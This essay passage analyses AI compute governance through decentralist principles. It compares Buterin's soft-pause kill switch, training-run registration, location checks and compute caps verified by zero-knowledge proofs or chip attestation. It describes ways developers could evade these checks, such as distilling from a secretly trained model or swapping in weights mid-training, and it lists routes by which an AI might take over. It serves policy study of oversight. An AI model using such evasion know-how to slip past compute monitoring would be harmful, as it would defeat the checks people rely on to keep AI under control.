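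A fixed limit would work better. The secure component could count the weeks it has spent without signatures and, after 104 of them, let the chip run freely for the rest of its life. That would cap both a pause and what a blackmailer could threaten at the two years Buterin has in mind. But it would give owners a new reason to tamper with the component's clock, because moving it forward two years would end the pause at once. More fundamentally, nobody can promise that AI will be safe to restart after 104 weeks. Because nobody could extend the pause, a decentralist would want the limit built into the chip, while someone afraid of losing control of AI would want it left out.

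## Which verifiable limits are compatible with decentralist principles

Crypto writers use "decentralization" to mean several principles, and a limit on AI can fit some of them while breaking others. For example, a pause that expired automatically after two years would still stop people from using chips they own. Whether a decentralist could accept that depends on which principle she cares about most.

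### Five principles

- **No privileged party.** A rule should treat everyone alike, and anyone should be able to see that it does. Buterin set out this idea, credible neutrality, in a 2020 essay for the website Nakamoto.
- **Use without permission.** Nobody should need approval to use a system. In its *Mandate*, the Ethereum Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports the network's development, insists that no one be able to "selectively exclude valid use".
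- **Privacy.** People should decide what to disclose and to whom. The Foundation's reason is political: it thinks that powerful people who gain the ability to restrict privacy never give it up.
- **Checking instead of trusting.** The Foundation wants all code to be public and simple enough for many people to verify. If only a few experts understand a system, everyone else still has to trust them.
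- **Freedom to leave or copy.** People unhappy with a system should be able to copy its code and start their own version, or keep running the old version when others change it, as the people behind Ethereum Classic did.

Buterin's essay gives four rules for making a system credibly neutral: don't write particular people or outcomes into it, let the public verify that it works as described, keep it simple, and don't change it often. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is credibly neutral, but "Bob gets 1000 coins" isn't, even if Bob deserves them. Kleros designed its decentralized court around these rules.

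The *Mandate* is about Ethereum and takes no position on limits to AI. The Defiant's *Is the EF Mandate What Ethereum Needs?* describes a split over it within Ethereum's own community, between cypherpunks, who want cryptography to protect individuals from powerful institutions, and pragmatists, who thought it too idealistic.

The Foundation wants people to have the final say over their own computing, but only "without violating anyone else's" right to the same. A developer whose AI system escaped control could violate that right for many people. Decentralists can therefore support some limits on AI without giving up their principles, but they still have to decide which ones.

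### Six limits compared

| Limit | No privileged party | Use without permission | Privacy | Outsiders can check | Freedom to leave or copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Mostly, but armies escape it | Yes | Partly | Only after harm | Yes, if users are liable |
| Registration of large training runs | Only if armies register too | Yes, if officials can't refuse | Partly | Only with inspections | For small runs |
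| Location checks | Not if they target some countries | Yes, if they only report | Mostly | Yes, if the chip's key is safe | Within permitted countries |
| Soft pause | Among chip owners, but not signers | Not during a pause | Yes | Yes, if signatures are public | No |
| Moratorium on new data centers | No, it favours existing owners | Not for builders | Yes | Yes | Only if other places allow building |
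| Compute cap with proofs | Yes, if it binds armies | Below the cap | Mostly | Yes, in principle | Below the cap |

Of these limits, liability is the most compatible with permissionless use, because a developer can start work without asking anyone. But it is hardly a verifiable limit. A court examines the developer's precautions only after something has gone wrong, so outsiders can't tell beforehand whether she is careful.

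Registration is compatible with use without permission only if the registrar has no power to refuse. A birth registry, for example, has to record every child, whereas a licensing office may turn applicants away. Crypto offers a way to do without the registrar, since developers could publish a notice of each large training run on a blockchain that accepts notices from anyone. Someone would still have to find people who trained large models without publishing a notice, and the law would have to punish them.

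American legislators want location checks in order to keep chips away from China. Buterin objects in *d/acc* that export controls rest on trusting "our side" and not the other. Location checks would be more neutral if every country's chips had to pass the same check, using landmark servers in several countries.

The soft pause protects privacy surprisingly well, because a chip only has to receive signatures and never reports what it is doing. The all-or-nothing design is also neutral among chip owners, but it gives the three organizations that sign a power nobody else has. Buterin's first rule forbids writing particular people into a system, and naming three organizations comes close to that.

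A moratorium on new data centers can be verified without cryptography or access to the computers, because anyone can see a building site. It also takes away less freedom than it seems to, since few places let people put up a large building without permission. Its main fault is that it protects companies that have already built, which a cap on everyone's size would not do.

### How to prove that a training run stayed small

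A cap on training compute fits more of the principles than a moratorium or a soft pause does, if developers can prove that they obey it without revealing their models. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer has used 5 × 10²⁵. A zero-knowledge proof could work like this:

1. She generates the model's starting weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by a public random procedure. Everyone then knows that the model starts from scratch.
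2. In each training step, her computers use some data to adjust the weights slightly. She makes a commitment to the new weights, which is a short fingerprint that she can't later match to different ones. She also proves that the new weights follow from the old ones by the declared method.
3. Each step has to start from the weights that the previous step produced, so the proofs form a chain from the random weights to the finished model.
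4. The proofs also count operations. A million steps of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations make 5 × 10²⁵. She combines all the proofs into one and reveals only that the total is below 10²⁶.
5. Anyone can check the combined proof against the fingerprint of the finished model.

The checker doesn't have to repeat the training. Most of the work in a training step is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck for testing such sums. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge, the developer's computer answers it, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false answer almost certainly fails one of them.

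A proof can show that a developer stayed within a limit while keeping nearly everything else secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for fine-tuning that hides the training examples and the changes they cause in the model. The proof reveals only fingerprints, the budgets used, and whether the training followed an agreed policy.

Secure chips could produce similar evidence by attestation. In the FlexHEG design, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, recording how many operations went into them. The next processor would add its own count and pass the receipt on. Petrie and colleagues show how the final receipt could omit the individual amounts and confirm only that the total was below the limit.

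The processors would have to track where each amount of work came from so that none is counted twice. Suppose group A of chips does 30 units of work and passes its results to groups B and C, which do 25 and 20 units of their own. If B and C both include A's work in their receipts, the total comes to 105 units instead of 75, and an honest developer would appear to have broken a limit of 100.

Both methods have the same loophole. A company could secretly train a huge model, use it to generate training data for a smaller one, and declare only the smaller one's training. The small model would benefit from the huge model's compute, but the proof would treat the generated data like any other data. Petrie and colleagues think engineers can probably solve this but list it as an open problem.

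### What the proof costs today

Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-center chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to a 90-day training run, the proof would take the same computers almost 250 years. A company would need about 1,000 times as many chips for the proof to keep up with the training. These estimates are probably too low, because the fine-tuning adjusts only a small add-on to the model, and leading models are much larger.

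The proofs are slow partly because AI chips get their speed from rough arithmetic with short numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic with numbers up to 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate result, which amounts to about 2.9 terabytes of data for one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than running a finished model because it takes so long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the ones before.

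A company that has to show which model answers its customers could prove only a random sample of its answers, which would take less computation than proving them all. If the company secretly used a different model for 5% of its answers, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of catching it. But one proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes almost 15 minutes.

Random checks work much less well for training, because a developer needs only one false step to cheat. The developer could train a small model honestly, swap in the weights of a large model trained in secret, and then continue training honestly. An auditor who checked one step in 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of choosing the false one. The auditor could improve those odds by checking the steps where the weights changed most, but the developer could try to disguise the swap as many smaller changes.

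Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proof of a full training run "prohibitively expensive" and prove something else. The developer first commits to the finished model. An auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. She can't tailor the model to the test because she has already committed to it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking them took less than half a second. (The timing doesn't cover a complete proof.)

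This approach could show that a model does well on a safety test, but it can't show how much compute the training used. It also works poorly for enforcing a cap on ability, because the developer would want a low score and could train the model to do badly on anything that looked like a test. The proof would then accurately record the model's bad answers.

Attestation is much faster than zero-knowledge proof, and Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that can attest to the work done inside it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this kind of attestation needs more research and development before governments could rely on it. Decentralists therefore have to choose between zero-knowledge proofs, which are still impractical for large models, and faster attestation, which requires trusting what a company says about its own chips.

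Researchers are looking for evidence that wouldn't depend on the chipmaker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without any processor that both sides have to trust. Electricity meters would be simpler, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026) tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, with the inspector also able to rerun the declared work.

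### Computers that nobody declared

Even a perfect proof that one model stayed under the cap can't show whether a second model in another building did too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors check what developers declare, account for all the work in known data centers, and look for hidden ones.

Checking how much computation a developer has used is hard even in a known data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An inspector would find a gap half as large as the declared run, and a dishonest developer could give the same explanation for it as an honest one.

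Mathematical methods can't find hidden data centers, so investigators have to. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Under the original idea for FlexHEG, authorities wouldn't need to know where the chips were or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was unrealistic for early versions, because people would have to inspect the chips for tampering, and inspectors would need a list of owners and addresses.

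Cryptography can thus keep a model secret, but it can't yet hide a large data center from an inspector. Many decentralists might accept this, because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is already hard to hide. They would find it much harder to accept for a rack of chips in someone's garage.

### Can mathematics remove the need for permission?

Cryptography eases the conflict between verifiable limits and privacy, and proofs that needed less computation would ease the conflict over trust. Cryptography seems unable to reconcile limits with permissionless use, because any limit must sometimes stop someone.

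But Ethereum also has rules that stop people. If someone tries to spend the same coin twice, every computer on the network rejects the second payment, and nobody calls this censorship. The rule applies to everyone, and no official decides whether to enforce it. A compute cap built into every chip could work the same way. Much of what decentralists dislike about such a cap is the official who grants permission. Cryptography can remove that official, though the cap would still block people from exceeding it.

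A compute cap is harder to reconcile with the freedom to leave. Like the soft pause, it would have to bind people who disagreed with it, so nobody could leave with 100,000 unrestricted chips. Someone also has to choose the cap, and owners of capped chips would have to accept the treaty's limit.

A cap on training needn't stop people from copying finished models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, and treats attestation as a possible basis for checking compliance. A decentralist could accept the cap and still defend everyone's right to download any model trained below it. This protects a freedom that most users have while limiting one that only a few companies can afford to use.

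### Three replies from decentralists

One reply is that limiting only very large operators protects everyone else's freedom. Baker and colleagues design their checks with this aim, so they cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Buterin's exemption for consumer hardware follows similar reasoning. Baker and colleagues also warn that the checks could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

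A narrow limit works only while dangerous AI needs a large operator. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, which would use roughly as much power as a large supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of enforcement. Once it failed, governments would have to inspect far more people or let the limit lapse, so the limit can stay narrow for only a few years.

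Another reply is that any exception destroys the principle, though no leading figure says this quite so flatly about AI. The Ethereum Foundation comes closest when writing about its own network, treating its principles as non-negotiable and ruling out "kill switches" in its work. Verdon reaches a similar conclusion about AI because he expects any working limit to grow until it covers every computer, and the falling threshold gives him some support. But he has also admitted that some technologies may deserve a ban, so he doesn't consistently hold that every exception destroys the principle.

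Buterin has proposed a kill switch for most of the world's AI computing, which is awkward given his role at the Ethereum Foundation, where a later post (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) lists him as a board member. He could answer that people choose to use Ethereum and mostly bear the risks themselves, whereas a runaway AI could kill people who never chose to use it. That is a good reason to apply different rules, but it means giving up the idea that what is right for a blockchain is right for all computing.

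Buterin replies that a limit is acceptable if it is symmetrical, temporary and publicly verifiable. He wants agreements that "limit everyone on an equal footing" for one or two years. This position builds on his 2020 essay, which criticizes people for leaving important problems unsolved rather than adopting a rule that isn't perfectly neutral. When no neutral solution exists, he would adopt an imperfect one with safeguards, such as an expiry date or a way for people to leave.

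His soft pause has only some of these safeguards. Its two-year expiry is only an intention unless engineers build it into the chip, and there is no way to leave. Still, the pause is the most defensible of the three replies. It doesn't depend on dangerous AI staying large forever, as the first does, and unlike the second, it offers something to people who fear losing control. The expiry also makes practical sense because better algorithms would weaken the pause anyway.

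### What each side would have to give up

Decentralists would have to accept that the largest operators can't leave the agreement or keep their data centers secret. Effective accelerationists would have to accept a temporary, universal cap and name the events that would justify it. In return, they would avoid what they fear most, a licensing office that can approve one company and refuse another.

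People who want to prevent loss of control would give up at least as much. A symmetrical rule can't stop one reckless laboratory while its careful competitors continue. The limit might expire before researchers knew how to make AI safe, and the exemption for small users would become more dangerous every year. If these campaigners insisted on the power to extend the limit and inspect everyone, they would confirm Verdon's prediction.

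Governments would have to make the largest concession by putting their own militaries under the same cap. Decentralists and safety campaigners could agree on every detail and still fail if the militaries refused. Exempting militaries would violate the first principle and leave out the developers that Buterin considers most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Defence without a limit

Some decentralists may prefer to build defences instead of setting a limit. In *d/acc*, Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: breaking into computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. His cyber, biological and information defences each counter one of these.

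These defences would make a takeover harder, but they wouldn't fully prevent loss of control. An AI might find a fourth way, or people might gradually hand over every important decision without any attack. The defences may also not be ready in time, which is why Buterin turned to limits. A limit isn't a complete solution either, because people who did nothing during a pause would face much the same danger when it ended.

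How much freedom to give up for the extra time depends partly on how likely disaster is. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, down slightly from about 10% the year before. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called odds of around 10% almost the most inconvenient possible, because at one in 10,000 the benefits of speed would clearly outweigh the risk, and at one in two nobody sensible would carry on as before.

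Suppose the chance of extinction is 9%, and defences alone would lower it to 6%, while adding a two-year pause would lower it to 3%. The pause then removes three percentage points of risk. But Buterin also fears a world government with AI so powerful that nobody could ever escape it. If that would be as bad as extinction, a switch is worth having only if it adds less than three points to the chance of such a government. A decentralist who expects the signers to abuse their power would put the added risk above three points and reject the switch. One who trusts the safeguards would put it below three, and could support the switch because she doesn't want any person or machine to have power over everyone else, which is also why she supports Ethereum.
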